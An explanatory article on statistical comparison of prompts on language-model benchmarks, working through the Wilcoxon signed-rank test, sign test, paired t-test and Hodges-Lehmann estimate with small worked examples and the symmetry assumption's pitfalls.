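# Comparing prompting methods on language model benchmarks with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test and Cliff's delta

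## What must be shown before one prompt can be called better than another?

When one prompt scores higher than another on the same benchmark questions, researchers have to say whether the lead is more than luck and how large it is. They often use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to answer the first question and Cliff's delta to answer the second. However, benchmark scores do not always meet the conditions under which these statistics work well.

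### Benchmarks, prompts and scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with an agreed way of scoring the answers. A prompt is the text that a model receives along with an item, such as instructions, worked examples or a request to reason before answering. Many systems do more than send a single prompt. They may look up documents, call the model several times or have it check a draft. The whole process from item to final answer is called a pipeline. Adding a checking step is a bigger change than rewording an instruction, but the statistical comparison is the same in both cases, version A against version B.

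For a fair comparison, everything except the change under study has to stay the same. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), nine countries and the European Union recommend that evaluators always apply the same scoring criteria and graders, so that they compare the outputs rather than differences in judging. They also recommend adjusting prompts on one set of items and reporting results on another, and they call failing to do so "one of the most common and consequential mistakes". A researcher who rewrites prompt B five times while watching its score on the final items has fitted B to those items. Some of the gain will probably vanish on new items, and no statistical test on the final scores can correct for this.

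On many items, the model gets 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, as with multiple-choice questions and programming tasks where the code either passes its tests or fails. Open-ended tasks, such as writing a summary, usually need a rubric, which lists grades (say 1 to 5) and describes what an answer must contain to earn each one. A person or a second language model, called an LLM judge, can apply the rubric. Continuous scores can fall anywhere in a range, like the percentage of required facts that an answer contains.

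The scoring scale limits what differences a comparison can detect. When answers are scored right or wrong, the difference between two scores can only be -1, 0 or 1, so it can't show how much better one answer is. Grades from 1 to 5 can differ by at most four points, and many items will show no difference. Scores out of 100 allow far more possible differences.

### Could the gain be chance, and does it matter?

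Suppose one system gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses these numbers to show how little such a lead means. If a system answers half of all such questions correctly, the number it gets right in a random batch of 100 has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. Two equally good systems will therefore often differ by two or more correct answers.

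Wang's example holds even if each system always gives the same answer to the same question, which can puzzle a newcomer. The second system did get two more right, so where does chance come in? It comes in through the choice of items. The benchmark's makers could have written another 100 questions just as good, and the lead might have gone the other way. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes this explicit by treating the items as a random draw from an endless, unseen population of similar questions. (Models also vary their answers from run to run, which adds a further source of chance.)

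Some claims about a prompt concern only the questions in the benchmark. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, calls performance on those questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because it has to allow for which questions happened to be included in the benchmark, and NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Someone who recommends a prompt to other people is nearly always making a claim about generalized accuracy.

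Published rankings often rest on score gaps that are small for the number of items tested. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) examined 40 pairwise comparisons of models on a public leaderboard. In 11 of them, the benchmark had too few items for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the displayed size at the usual 5% threshold. Those 11 rankings may still be right, but a benchmark of that size is a poor way to settle them.

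A real gain can also be too small to be worth having. Half a percentage point is a poor return if prompt B triples the cost of every answer, but for a service that handles a million questions a day, it means 5,000 more correct answers daily. We can estimate the gain statistically, but whether it is large enough to matter depends on what the answers are for.

### P-values, effect sizes and confidence intervals

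To account for chance, a test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that the prompts do not differ. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For example, prompts A and B might get different scores on ten items, with B ahead on nine. If neither prompt is better, each item is like the toss of a fair coin. A split of nine to one or more lopsided, in either direction, occurs in 22 of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses, so the p-value is about 0.02. Such a result would be rare if the prompts were equally good, so it is evidence against the null hypothesis.

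*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that the p-value calculation assumes the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot also give the probability that the hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.02 therefore does not mean there is a 2% chance that the prompts are equally good. The paper adds that the calculation makes many other assumptions, including that nobody chose the result for publication because its p-value was small. A large p-value does not show that two prompts are equally good, because even a big difference can go undetected when there are few items.

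A small p-value does not show that one prompt is much better than another. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) gives the American Statistical Association's six principles for reading p-values. The fifth is that a p-value does not measure the size of an effect or the importance of a result, since any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value if the sample is large enough. Greenland and colleagues give two examples. In the first, two trials both find a difference of 3 units, but their p-values are 0.003 and 0.13 because one trial measured the difference twice as precisely. In the second, both p-values are 0.003, although one trial found a difference of 3 and the other a difference of 12.

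By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when p is below 0.05. This threshold is arbitrary, and results close to it can fall on either side for trivial reasons. Kotawala gives an example from HellaSwag, a benchmark of 10,042 items, where the models gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B were 0.46 percentage points apart. Two standard versions of the test, run on the same data, gave p-values of 0.049 and 0.054, so whether a paper reported a difference could have depended on which version it used.

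Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found these mistakes in every group, including people with substantial statistical training. Asking a chatbot may not help. McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, found that the versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude they tested also treated results on either side of 0.05 as different in kind, even when the prompt included the Association's principles.

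An effect size measures how large a difference is, rather than how strong the evidence is that it isn't due to chance. The simplest is the average gain in the benchmark's own units, such as 4 percentage points, which works well when those units mean something to the reader. A gain of 0.3 grades on a rubric is less clear, because the step from 2 to 3 may be much harder than the step from 4 to 5. This is one reason some researchers prefer effect sizes that use only which score is higher, such as Cliff's delta.

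An effect size computed from a sample is an estimate, and a confidence interval puts a range around it. For an average over many items, the usual 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error measures how much the average would typically vary between random draws of items. It equals the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of items, so quadrupling the number of items halves it.

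Miller illustrates this with two invented models on real benchmarks. On MATH, which has 5,000 items, the first model leads by 2.5 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 3.8. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 items, it trails by 3.1 points, with an interval from 7.2 points behind to 1.0 ahead. Readers can see at a glance from the intervals that the larger gap is less certain, which they could not see from a p-value alone.

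If researchers repeatedly computed 95% confidence intervals in valid studies, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect, as Greenland and colleagues explain. Any single interval either contains the true effect or does not, so the 95% is not the chance that the effect lies inside that interval, though it is often misread that way.

### Why both prompts should answer the same items

In a paired design, every prompt runs on the same items, so the researcher can compare scores item by item. The paired difference is the score under prompt B minus the score under prompt A on the same item. Wang compares running prompts on different items to judging two students by different exams. If one student scored 50% this year and the other scored 60% last year, last year's exam may have been easier. Giving both students the same exam would rule out that explanation.

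The benefit follows from a formula for the variance of the paired differences:

Var(B − A) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

Var(A) and Var(B) measure how widely each prompt's scores spread from item to item. Much of that spread exists because some items are harder than others, whichever prompt is used. Cov(A, B), the covariance, measures how far the two sets of scores rise and fall together. When both prompts do well on the easy items and badly on the hard ones, the covariance is positive, and subtracting it twice removes the variation they share. If the prompts are tested on different items, there is no covariance to subtract. Pairing also leaves the variance unchanged if the scores are uncorrelated.

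Miller works out a moderate case. Let both sets of scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5. Each variance is 1/12 and the covariance is 1/24. Without pairing, the variance of the difference is 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6. With pairing it is 1/6 − 2/24 = 1/12 + 1/12 − 1/12 = 1/12 for a correlation of 0.5 

between the two sets, which is half as much. (Miller states the saving as a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but the formula with these values gives a half.) Whenever the two variances are equal, the share of the variance that pairing removes is simply the correlation.

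Pairing gives savings of a similar order on real benchmarks. Wang estimates that two models that each get about half of HumanEval right must differ by about 11 percentage points to reach p < 0.05 in an unpaired comparison, against about 8 points in a paired one. Across the 40 leaderboard comparisons, Kotawala found that the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired one. Both sets of figures come from comparisons between different models. The same items should usually be hard for two prompts given to the same model, even more than for two different models, so pairing should help at least as much when comparing prompts.

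To get this benefit, researchers have to keep the score of every item under every prompt, because the covariance can't be calculated from two averages with separate error bars. Overlapping error bars also don't rule out a statistically significant difference. Greenland and colleagues give an example in which two 95% intervals overlap but the test for a difference yields p = 0.03.

### Eight items as a worked example

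The later calculations use a small invented data set so that they are easy to check by hand. A model answers the same eight items with each of two prompts, and each answer gets a score out of 100.

| Item | Prompt A | Prompt B | Paired difference (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| 2 | 20 | 22 | +2 |
| 3 | 30 | 33 | +3 |
| 4 | 40 | 44 | +4 |
| 5 | 50 | 55 | +5 |
| 6 | 60 | 66 | +6 |
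| 7 | 70 | 77 | +7 |
| 8 | 80 | 88 | +8 |
| Mean | 45 | 49.25 | +4.25 |

Prompt B scores 4.25 points higher on average. It scores higher on seven items and lower on one, by a single point. Scores vary far more between items than between prompts, ranging from about 10 to almost 90, while no paired difference exceeds 8.

Var(A) is 600, Var(B) is 748.5 and the covariance is 670, so the variance of the paired differences is 600 + 748.5 − 1,340 = 8.5. If the same scores had come from two separate sets of eight items, the relevant variance would be 600 + 748.5 = 1,348.5. The standard error of the 4.25-point gain is about 1 point with pairing and about 13 points without it. Real scores are never this strongly correlated, so researchers should expect a much smaller difference in practice.

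The signed-rank test uses the right-hand column. *Individual Comparisons by Ranking Methods* (Wilcoxon, 1945; reprinted 1992) introduced the test. It opens by distinguishing unpaired measurements from paired comparisons, which yield a series of differences. Cliff's delta, which Norman Cliff set out in 1993, instead measures how often a score drawn at random from one group is higher than a score drawn at random from the other, minus how often it is lower.

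## How does the Wilcoxon signed-rank test work?

In the worked example, prompt B beat prompt A on seven of the eight items, and its one loss was the smallest difference in the table. Counting only wins and losses would ignore how small that loss was. The signed-rank test gives larger differences more weight, but it uses only the order of their sizes, not the exact values. Geyer (2003), in *Stat 5102 Notes*, places it between two older tests: the sign test, which uses only the direction of each difference, and the t-test, which uses the exact sizes.

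### From scores to rank sums

The calculation has four steps:

1. Take the paired difference (B − A) on each item.
2. Ignoring the signs, rank the differences from 1 (the smallest) to n (the largest).
3. Give each rank the sign of its difference.
4. Add up the ranks of the positive differences to get W+, and the ranks of the negative differences to get W−.

Three items with differences of +6, −2 and +15 have ranks of 2, 1 and 3. Their signed ranks are +2, −1 and +3, so W+ is 5 and W− is 1. If the last difference were +90 instead of +15, its rank would still be 3 and both sums would stay the same.

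The ranks from 1 to n always add up to n(n + 1)/2, so W+ determines W−. In the eight-item data the differences are −1 and then +2 to +8, which means that each rank happens to equal the size of its difference. W+ is 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 8 = 35 and W− is 1, out of a total of 36. Papers and programs label these sums differently. The statistics language R prints W+ under the name V, and many printed tables use the smaller of the two sums, so "V = 35" and "W = 1" can describe the same result. (Equal differences and differences of zero need extra rules, because the ranking is then no longer unique.)

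### What chance alone would produce

If the two prompts are equally good, a difference of +6 should be as likely as one of −6. In SciPy, a Python library that includes the test, the null hypothesis is that the differences are distributed symmetrically about zero, which is stricter than an average difference of zero. If this holds and the items are independent, each rank's sign is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others.

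Eight coins can land in 2^8 = 256 equally likely ways. W− is 0 in one of them, where every rank is positive, and 1 in another, where only rank 1 is negative. These are the only two patterns at least as good for prompt B as the observed result, so the probability of such a result is 2/256. A two-sided p-value also counts the two patterns that favour prompt A at least as strongly, so p = 4/256 ≈ 0.016.

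That calculation doesn't use the scores themselves. Any eight differences with distinct absolute values have the ranks 1 to 8, regardless of the benchmark or the spread of the scores, so the same table of probabilities works for all of them.

Listing every pattern soon becomes impossible, since 100 items have about 10^30 of them. It is enough, however, to count how many sets of ranks have each sum. Let N(n, s) be the number of ways to choose ranks from 1 to n that add up to s. A choice that leaves out rank n must get the whole of s from the smaller ranks. A choice that includes rank n needs only s − n from them. Therefore

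N(n, s) = N(n − 1, s) + N(n − 1, s − n)

The count starts from N(0, 0) = 1, because there is one way to choose nothing, and N is zero for any impossible sum. The counts for four items are the counts for three items plus a copy of those counts shifted four places to the right.

| Sum of the chosen ranks | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
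| Three items | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, moved four places | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four items | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For example, with four items there are two ways to reach a sum of 5, 2 + 3 and 1 + 4. Dividing each count by 2^n gives the probability of that value of W+. *Extended Tables of the Wilcoxon Matched Pair Signed Rank Statistic* (McCornack, 1965) used this recursion on an IBM mainframe to compute the distribution for every sample size from 4 to 100. For 1,000 items, the recursion takes fewer than 200 million additions, which a laptop can do in seconds.

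### The normal approximation

For larger samples, many programs approximate the distribution of W+ with a normal curve instead of using exact counts. The approximation is easy to derive from a game described in *A053632*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. A player tosses a fair coin n times and wins 1 dollar if toss 1 is heads, 2 dollars if toss 2 is heads, and so on. The player's total winnings have the same distribution as W+.

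Toss k pays k dollars or nothing with equal probability, so the payment has a mean of k/2 and a variance of k²/4. The tosses are independent, which means that both the means and the variances add up:

Mean of W+ = (1 + 2 + … + n)/2 = n(n + 1)/4

Variance of W+ = (1² + 2² + … + n²)/4 = n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/24

When n is large, no single rank makes up much of the total, and the distribution of W+ under the null hypothesis approaches a normal curve. To get an approximate p-value, one subtracts the mean of this distribution from W+, divides by its standard deviation and looks up the result, z, in a normal table.

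For eight items the mean is 18 and the variance is 51, so the standard deviation is about 7.14. The observed W+ of 35 gives z = 17/7.14 = 2.38 and a two-sided p of 0.017, close to the exact 0.016. Because W+ can only take whole values while the normal curve is smooth, some programs first move W+ half a point towards the mean. This continuity correction makes the approximation slightly worse here, giving p = 0.021. McCornack predicted that a single correction would help at some probability levels and hurt at others, because the uncorrected approximation is sometimes too low and sometimes too high.

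McCornack compared the approximate and exact probabilities for samples of 20 to 100 pairs. With more than 35 pairs, the approximation was within 10% of the exact value at one-sided probabilities of 0.05, 0.025 and 0.005. At 0.0005, it was still more than 10% too large with 100 pairs. For a benchmark with hundreds of items, the approximation will rarely change whether a result near the 5% threshold is significant, but the exact digits of a very small p-value are unreliable.

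### The sign test and the t-test on the same items

The sign test gives p = 0.070 for the eight items, compared with 0.016 for the signed-rank test. Of the 256 sign patterns, one has no losses and eight have exactly one. The sign test treats all nine as at least as favorable to prompt B as the observed result, and doubling to include the other direction gives 18/256. The signed-rank test excludes seven of those nine patterns because their one loss is on a larger difference than the loss in the data.

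Suppose the loss had been the largest difference, with prompt B 8 points worse on item 8 and 1 point better on item 1. There would still be seven wins and one loss, so the sign test would still give 0.070. But W− would rise from 1 to 8, and the signed-rank p-value would rise to 50/256, or 0.195. Ranking the differences by size also allows more possible results than counting wins. For eight pairs, *Distribution of Wilcoxon Signed Rank Statistic* counts 37 possible values of W+, against 9 possible numbers of wins.

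The paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error. Here that is 4.25/1.03 = 4.12, which gives a p-value of about 0.004, compared with 0.016 for the signed-rank test. The p-values differ because the two tests work out what chance would produce in different ways. The t-test assumes that the differences follow a normal curve, on which results far out in the tails are very rare. The signed-rank test only counts sign patterns. Even if prompt B had won on all eight items, the signed-rank p-value would have been 2/256, or 0.008, which is still larger than the t-test's. Ranking discards no information in this data set, since each rank equals the size of its difference. The t-test's smaller p-value therefore depends on the assumption of a normal curve, and eight differences are too few to check whether that curve fits.

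The signed-rank test and the t-test often give more similar p-values when there is more data. Geyer ran three tests on 15 values, of which 12 were positive and the three negative ones had ranks 2, 4 and 5. The p-values were 0.035 for the sign test, 0.0034 for the signed-rank test and 0.0027 for the t-test.

### Estimating the size of the gain

The signed-rank test comes with its own estimate of prompt B's gain in points, based on another way of calculating W+.

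A Walsh average is the average of two paired differences, or of one difference with itself. A set of n differences has n(n + 1)/2 Walsh averages, which is also the sum of the ranks. W+ equals the number of positive Walsh averages. Geyer calls this fact "non-obvious", but it has a short proof.

The difference with rank 5 can be averaged with itself and with the four differences of lower rank, which makes five averages. Its absolute value is at least as large as its partner's in each pair, so all five averages are positive if it is positive, and none are if it is negative. In the same way, a positive difference with rank k contributes k positive averages. Each pair is counted once, with its higher-ranked member, so the number of positive averages equals the sum of the ranks of the positive differences.

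*Another Argument in Favour of Wilcoxon's Signed Rank Test* (2013) expresses the same count as a formula, where W+ is the number of pairs with a positive sum plus the number of positive observations. In the eight-item data, all 28 pairs of different items have a positive sum, including −1 and +2, and seven of the single differences are positive, so W+ is again 35.

Suppose that prompt B is θ points better than prompt A. Subtracting θ from every difference should then leave only chance, and we can check this by running the test on the new differences. The new W+ is the number of Walsh averages greater than θ. Chance alone would put it near n(n + 1)/4, which is half the number of Walsh averages. The value of θ that fits the data best is therefore the median of the Walsh averages. *Estimates of Location Based on Rank Tests* (Hodges and Lehmann, 1963) introduced estimates of this kind, and this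 one is now called the Hodges-Lehmann estimate.

The eight items have 36 Walsh averages, ranging from −1 to 8. When sorted, the 18th and 19th are both 4.5, so the median, which is the Hodges-Lehmann estimate of the gain, is 4.5 points. The mean gain is 4.25 points. Both are effect sizes in the benchmark's units, so the Hodges-Lehmann estimate is natural to report next to a signed-rank p-value.

Hodges and Lehmann wanted estimates that a few gross errors could not ruin. If prompt A's answer to item 8 were cut off and scored 8 instead of 80, the difference would be +80 instead of +8. Its rank would still be 8, so the signed-rank p-value would stay at 0.016, and the Hodges-Lehmann estimate would stay at 4.5. The average gain would rise to 13.25 points, but its standard error would grow even faster, from 1.0 to 9.6. The t-test's p-value would therefore rise from 0.004 to about 0.21, even though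 prompt B would look better than before.

Geyer shows that in large samples, up to about 29% of the differences can take arbitrary values without moving the Hodges-Lehmann estimate arbitrarily far. The median of the differences can tolerate almost 50%, while a single extreme value can move the average by any amount. This resistance is useful when an extreme score comes from a mistake, such as a bug in the grading script. But if prompt A sometimes produces truncated answers, the average reflects the resulting lower scores and the Hodges-Lehmann estimate largely leaves them out.

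The estimate is also harder to interpret when the differences are not symmetric. It then describes the pseudomedian, which is the median of the average of two randomly drawn differences. The pseudomedian generally equals neither the mean nor the median gain, and Geyer doubts that anyone would want to estimate it for its own sake.

### A confidence interval from the same averages

A confidence interval contains all the values of θ that the test does not reject. With eight items, the two-sided p is 10/256 = 0.039 when the smaller rank sum is 3, and 14/256 = 0.055 when it is 4. At the 5% threshold, the test therefore rejects any θ with three or fewer Walsh averages on one side. The interval runs from the fourth-smallest Walsh average to the fourth-largest, which here is 1.5 to 7 points. Its confidence level is 1 − 0.039, or 96.1%.

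The sign test has an interval of the same kind, based on the sorted differences themselves, and its matching estimate is their median.

| Method | Estimated gain | Confidence interval | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign test | 4.5 | 2 to 7 | 93.0% |
| Signed-rank test | 4.5 | 1.5 to 7 | 96.1% |
| Paired t-test | 4.25 | 1.8 to 6.7 | 95% |

Neither counting method can give an exact 95% interval, because their probabilities move in steps. For the sign test, the next level above 93.0% is 99.2%, with an interval from −1 to 8. The steps shrink quickly as items are added, especially for the signed-rank test. With Geyer's 15 values, the levels on either side of 95% are 88.2% and 96.5% for the sign test, and 94.5% and 95.2% for the signed-rank test. Programs often print the requested level instead of the achieved one, which matters little for a benchmark with hundreds of items.

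### The smallest possible p-value

The p-value is smallest when one prompt wins on every item. Only two of the 2^n sign patterns are this extreme, one for each prompt, so the two-sided p-value can't be smaller than 2/2^n. With five pairs the minimum is 2/32 = 0.0625, which is above the 0.05 threshold however large the gains. With six pairs it is 2/64 = 0.031, so the result can fall below 0.05, but only if one prompt wins on all six items. Getting below 0.01 takes at least eight pairs, and getting below 0.001 takes at least eleven.

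This limit rarely affects a comparison over hundreds of items, but it rules out some designs with few pairs. If a researcher runs two prompts on five benchmarks and applies the test to the five pairs of average scores, the exact two-sided p-value is at least 0.0625, even if prompt B wins by 30 points on every benchmark. A one-sided test, which tests only for an advantage of prompt B, gives 0.031 for the same result, as *Lower Tail Probabilities for the Wilcoxon Signed Rank Statistic* shows, but the researcher must choose the direction before seeing any scores.

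With five pairs, the normal approximation can give a two-sided p-value below 0.05, even though the exact test cannot. If all five differences are positive, W+ is 15. Its mean under the null hypothesis is 7.5 and its standard deviation is 3.71, so z is 2.02 and the approximate p-value is 0.043. A continuity correction raises this to 0.059, much closer to the exact value of 0.0625.

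## What does the signed-rank test assume, and when does another test do better?

The signed-rank test's null hypothesis is that the paired differences are distributed symmetrically about zero. If it is true, gains of any given size are as common as losses of that size over the whole population of items, so 6-point gains are as common as 6-point losses.

### Where the symmetry comes from

Symmetry follows if the two prompts are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels would leave all the probabilities the same. A score of 40 under A and 46 under B is then as likely as 46 under A and 40 under B, so a difference (B minus A) of +6 is as likely as one of −6. The scores themselves can have a distribution of any shape. If most answers score near 100 and a few score near 0 under both prompts, each set of scores is skewed, but the distribution of differences is still symmetric.

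The signed-rank test can give a small p-value even when two prompts have the same overall distribution of scores. Suppose a benchmark has 600 items, split equally among three kinds, on which A scores 1, 2 and 3 while B scores 2, 3 and 1. Both prompts have the same overall distribution of scores, and so the same mean. But B scores 1 point higher than A on 400 items and 2 points lower on the other 200. The 2-point differences get the highest ranks, so the signed-rank test gives p = 0.014 in favour of A. The sign test gives a far smaller p-value in favour of B, because it counts only how many items each prompt does better on.

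Many accounts give the null hypothesis as "the median difference is zero". *Time for a change* (2016), a tutorial on comparing machine-learning classifiers, does too, but warns that the test is miscalibrated if the distribution isn't symmetric. A symmetric distribution has the same mean and median, so under symmetry the signed-rank test checks both. Without symmetry, it can reject the null hypothesis even when the median is zero. For example, suppose B loses between 0 and 1 point on half of all items and gains between 0 and 10 points on the other half, with every size in each range equally likely. The median difference is zero, but the gains take most of the high ranks, and a sample of 100 items would typically give a z of about 3.8. *The robusTest package* (2022), which describes a set of tests for R, concludes that the signed-rank test is not correctly calibrated for a median of zero in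 general.

*Using Score Distributions to Compare Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Parapar, Losada and colleagues, 2019) gives another common version, that the positive and negative ranks have equal sums. Since W+ counts the positive Walsh averages, this means that in the population, the average of two randomly drawn differences is positive half the time. Symmetry around zero is sufficient for this but not necessary. Suppose B gains 1 point on 70.7% of items and loses 20 points on the others. Two random differences are both gains with probability 0.707² = 0.5, and any pair with a loss in it has a negative average, so the rank sums are about equal in the long run. Even so, the test rejects about 9% of the time at the 5% threshold in large samples. The usual probabilities for W+ rely on the sign of a difference being independent of its size, as *The robusTest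 package* explains, and here every large difference is a loss.

The test can also be read as a test of medians when the differences aren't symmetric. *Wilcoxon signed rank test and its requirements*, a post on the R-help mailing list, points out that the test is a reliable guide to differences in medians if the change helps everyone or harms everyone, apart from measurement error. For prompts, this would mean that B never makes an answer worse except by chance. Most prompts probably don't meet this condition, since an instruction that helps with long problems may well spoil some short ones.

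### Better on 18 items, worse on average

Suppose a model answers the same 20 items under prompts A and B. B scores 1 point higher than A on 18 items and 20 points lower on each of the other two, perhaps because the grading script could not read the model's answers. The differences add up to 18 − 40 = −22 points, so B's mean is 1.1 points lower than A's.

The 18 gains are equal in size and share ranks 1 to 18, which gives each of them the average rank of 9.5. The two losses share ranks 19 and 20 and get 19.5 each. Therefore:

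W+ = 18 × 9.5 = 171

W− = 2 × 19.5 = 39

Under the null hypothesis, W+ has a mean of 105. Its variance is a quarter of the sum of the squared ranks, (18 × 9.5² + 2 × 19.5²)/4 = 596.25, so its standard deviation is 24.4. That gives z = 66/24.4 = 2.70 and a two-sided p-value of about 0.007, in B's favour. Counting all the sign patterns gives an exact p-value of 0.008. The Hodges-Lehmann estimate is also in B's favour, by 1 point.

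B could therefore be significantly better than A by the signed-rank test and still rank below A on a leaderboard of mean scores. Both calculations are right, but they weight the differences differently. A 20-point loss counts about twice as much as a 1-point gain in the signed-rank test (19.5 against 9.5) and 20 times as much in the mean. Rejecting the null hypothesis is also correct, because 18 small gains and two large losses would be very unusual if the prompts were exchangeable. However, the rejection is not evidence that B has the higher average.

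The mean is the right target when a loss matters in proportion to its size. If scores stand for money saved, facts included or points on a leaderboard, two losses of 20 points outweigh 18 gains of 1. Most claims that a prompt "improves performance" are about the mean, since that is the number in the results table. The signed-rank test is a better choice when the ordering of the gains and losses is more trustworthy than their exact sizes. The sign test is more direct when the question is how often B gives the better answer.

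### How often real differences are skewed

The most detailed case against the test comes from research on search engines, where evaluators also score competing systems on a shared set of queries. Urbano (2026), in *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*, took 1,209 sets of results from past search-engine evaluations and paired systems from the same evaluation, which gave 53,703 sets of paired differences. The paper measures the skewness of each set, which is zero for a symmetric distribution and moves away from zero as one tail becomes longer than the other. Half of the sets had a skewness above about 0.5 in absolute value, and a quarter were above about 1.

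Samples of 50 queries can look skewed by chance, especially when extreme values are common. Urbano compared the real differences with samples from symmetric distributions with equally heavy tails, and the real differences were still much more skewed.

A simulation then drew differences with these amounts of skewness and a true mean of zero, 100,000 times for each setting. A test of the mean should reject 5% of the time.

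| Skewness | Items | Signed-rank test rejects | Paired t-test rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50 | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| 0.25 | 500 | 7.7% | 5.1% |
| 0.25 | 5,000 | 32.1% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 50 | 9.2% | 5.4% |
| 1 | 500 | 45.2% | 5.1% |
| 1 | 5,000 | 100% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 50 | 31.6% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 500 | 99.2% | 5.4% |
| 3 | 5,000 | 100% | 5.1% |

When the differences are skewed, more data makes the problem worse for the signed-rank test. W+ centers on a value other than n(n + 1)/4, and the test detects this gap more reliably in a larger sample. The t-test improves with more data because the distribution of the average difference approaches a normal curve even when the differences are not normally distributed. But it can still be unreliable, and with a skewness of 5 and 50 items, it rejected 9.8% of the time. The 20-item example has an absolute skewness of about 2.7, so its t-test result also calls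 for some caution.

These rejections are false positives only for a claim about the mean. The simulated systems were not exchangeable, so the signed-rank test's own null hypothesis was false. This helps explain why earlier simulations disagreed about the test. Parapar and colleagues compared the same kinds of test on simulated search results. Urbano reports that their line of work found the signed-rank test's false positive rate to be under control and recommended the test. They generated both systems' results from the same model, which makes the systems exchangeable and the differences symmetric.

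The search-engine figures may not apply to prompts. Two systems built by different teams probably differ in more ways than two wordings of an instruction to one model, so the differences between prompts could be closer to symmetric. But if one prompt sometimes leads the model to break the answer format, the differences would have a long tail on one side and would not be symmetric. Researchers can check by plotting the paired differences, which is quick and more informative than relying on a general rule.

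### Choosing the test because normality failed

Researchers often test whether the scores follow a normal curve and switch from the t-test to the signed-rank test if they do not. Urbano traces this habit to statistics textbooks. Of the 25 he reviewed, 18 describe non-parametric methods, which include the signed-rank test, as free of one kind of assumption or another. About half of the books do not tell readers about the symmetry assumption.

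The routine goes wrong in two ways. First, it checks a condition that the t-test hardly needs. The t-test needs the average difference to be approximately normal, which is usually true with a few dozen items unless the skewness is severe. Benchmark scores are bounded and often discrete, so they can never be exactly normal, and a normality test on a large benchmark will nearly always reject normality. Some researchers also test each prompt's scores separately, although both the t-test and the signed-rank test use only the paired differences.

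Second, skewness is one of the easiest departures from normality to notice, and a researcher who sees a long tail on one side may switch to the signed-rank test, even though skewness harms it more than the t-test. Heavy tails on both sides are a much better reason to switch. In Urbano's simulations with heavy but symmetric tails, both tests had false positive rates close to 5% with 50 or more items. With such tails, the signed-rank test can also detect real gains more easily than the t-test.

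*Time for a change* says that a strict user should test for symmetry first, but adds that failing to reject symmetry does not prove that the differences are symmetric, and that in practice people skip the step. Choosing a test after looking at the data also affects the p-value. It is simpler to decide beforehand whether the claim is about the mean and choose the test accordingly.

### Can the differences be ranked?

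The signed-rank test assumes that differences can be ranked by size. Percentages of required facts meet this assumption, since a gain of 8 facts in 100 is larger than a gain of 3. Rubric grades may not, because their steps may be unequal. The test treats a rise from 3 to 5 as larger than a rise from 1 to 2, but if grade 1 means "unusable" and grade 2 means "usable with corrections", the rise from 1 to 2 may be the bigger improvement.

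Suppose B raises six answers from 4 to 5 and lowers three from 3 to 1. The gains share ranks 1 to 6 and the losses share ranks 7 to 9, so W+ is 21 and W− is 24, slightly in favour of A. Now suppose the rubric's designer numbers the top grade 8 instead of 5 because it is very hard to earn. The grades keep the same order, but each gain is now 4 points. W+ becomes 39 and W− becomes 6, which favours B with an exact p-value of 0.03.

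Textbooks disagree about this condition. Several of those in Urbano's review recommend the signed-rank test for ordinal data, where only the order of the values has meaning. According to another, ranking the differences requires equal steps between grades, and according to a third, the test needs a scale somewhere between ordinal and equal-step. The t-test doesn't avoid the problem, since it uses the exact size of every step. Only the sign test avoids it completely, giving p = 0.51 for the six gains and three losses under either numbering. A researcher who uses the signed-rank test on grades should be prepared to defend the claim that a two-grade change is always larger than a one-grade change.

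### What the other tests do with the same 20 items

The permutation test also flips signs, as the signed-rank test does, but it uses the differences themselves instead of their ranks. The researcher randomly flips the sign of each difference, recalculates the mean, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the mean is at least as far from zero as the observed mean. For the 20 items, the p-value can be worked out by hand. In half of all sign patterns, the two 20-point differences have the same sign, so the total is at least 40 − 18 = 22 points from zero, which is as far as the observed total. In the other half, they cancel, and the 18 small differences add up to at most 18 points. The p-value is therefore exactly 0.5.

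The bootstrap instead repeatedly draws 20 items at random from the 20 in the data, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the mean gain each time. The spread of these means gives a confidence interval. B leads by 1 point in the roughly 12% of draws that include neither of the two bad items, and is behind in all the others.

| Method | Result for the 20 items |
|---|---|
| Sign test | p = 0.0004, favours B |
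| Signed-rank test | p = 0.007, favours B |
| Paired t-test | p = 0.46, mean gain −1.1 |
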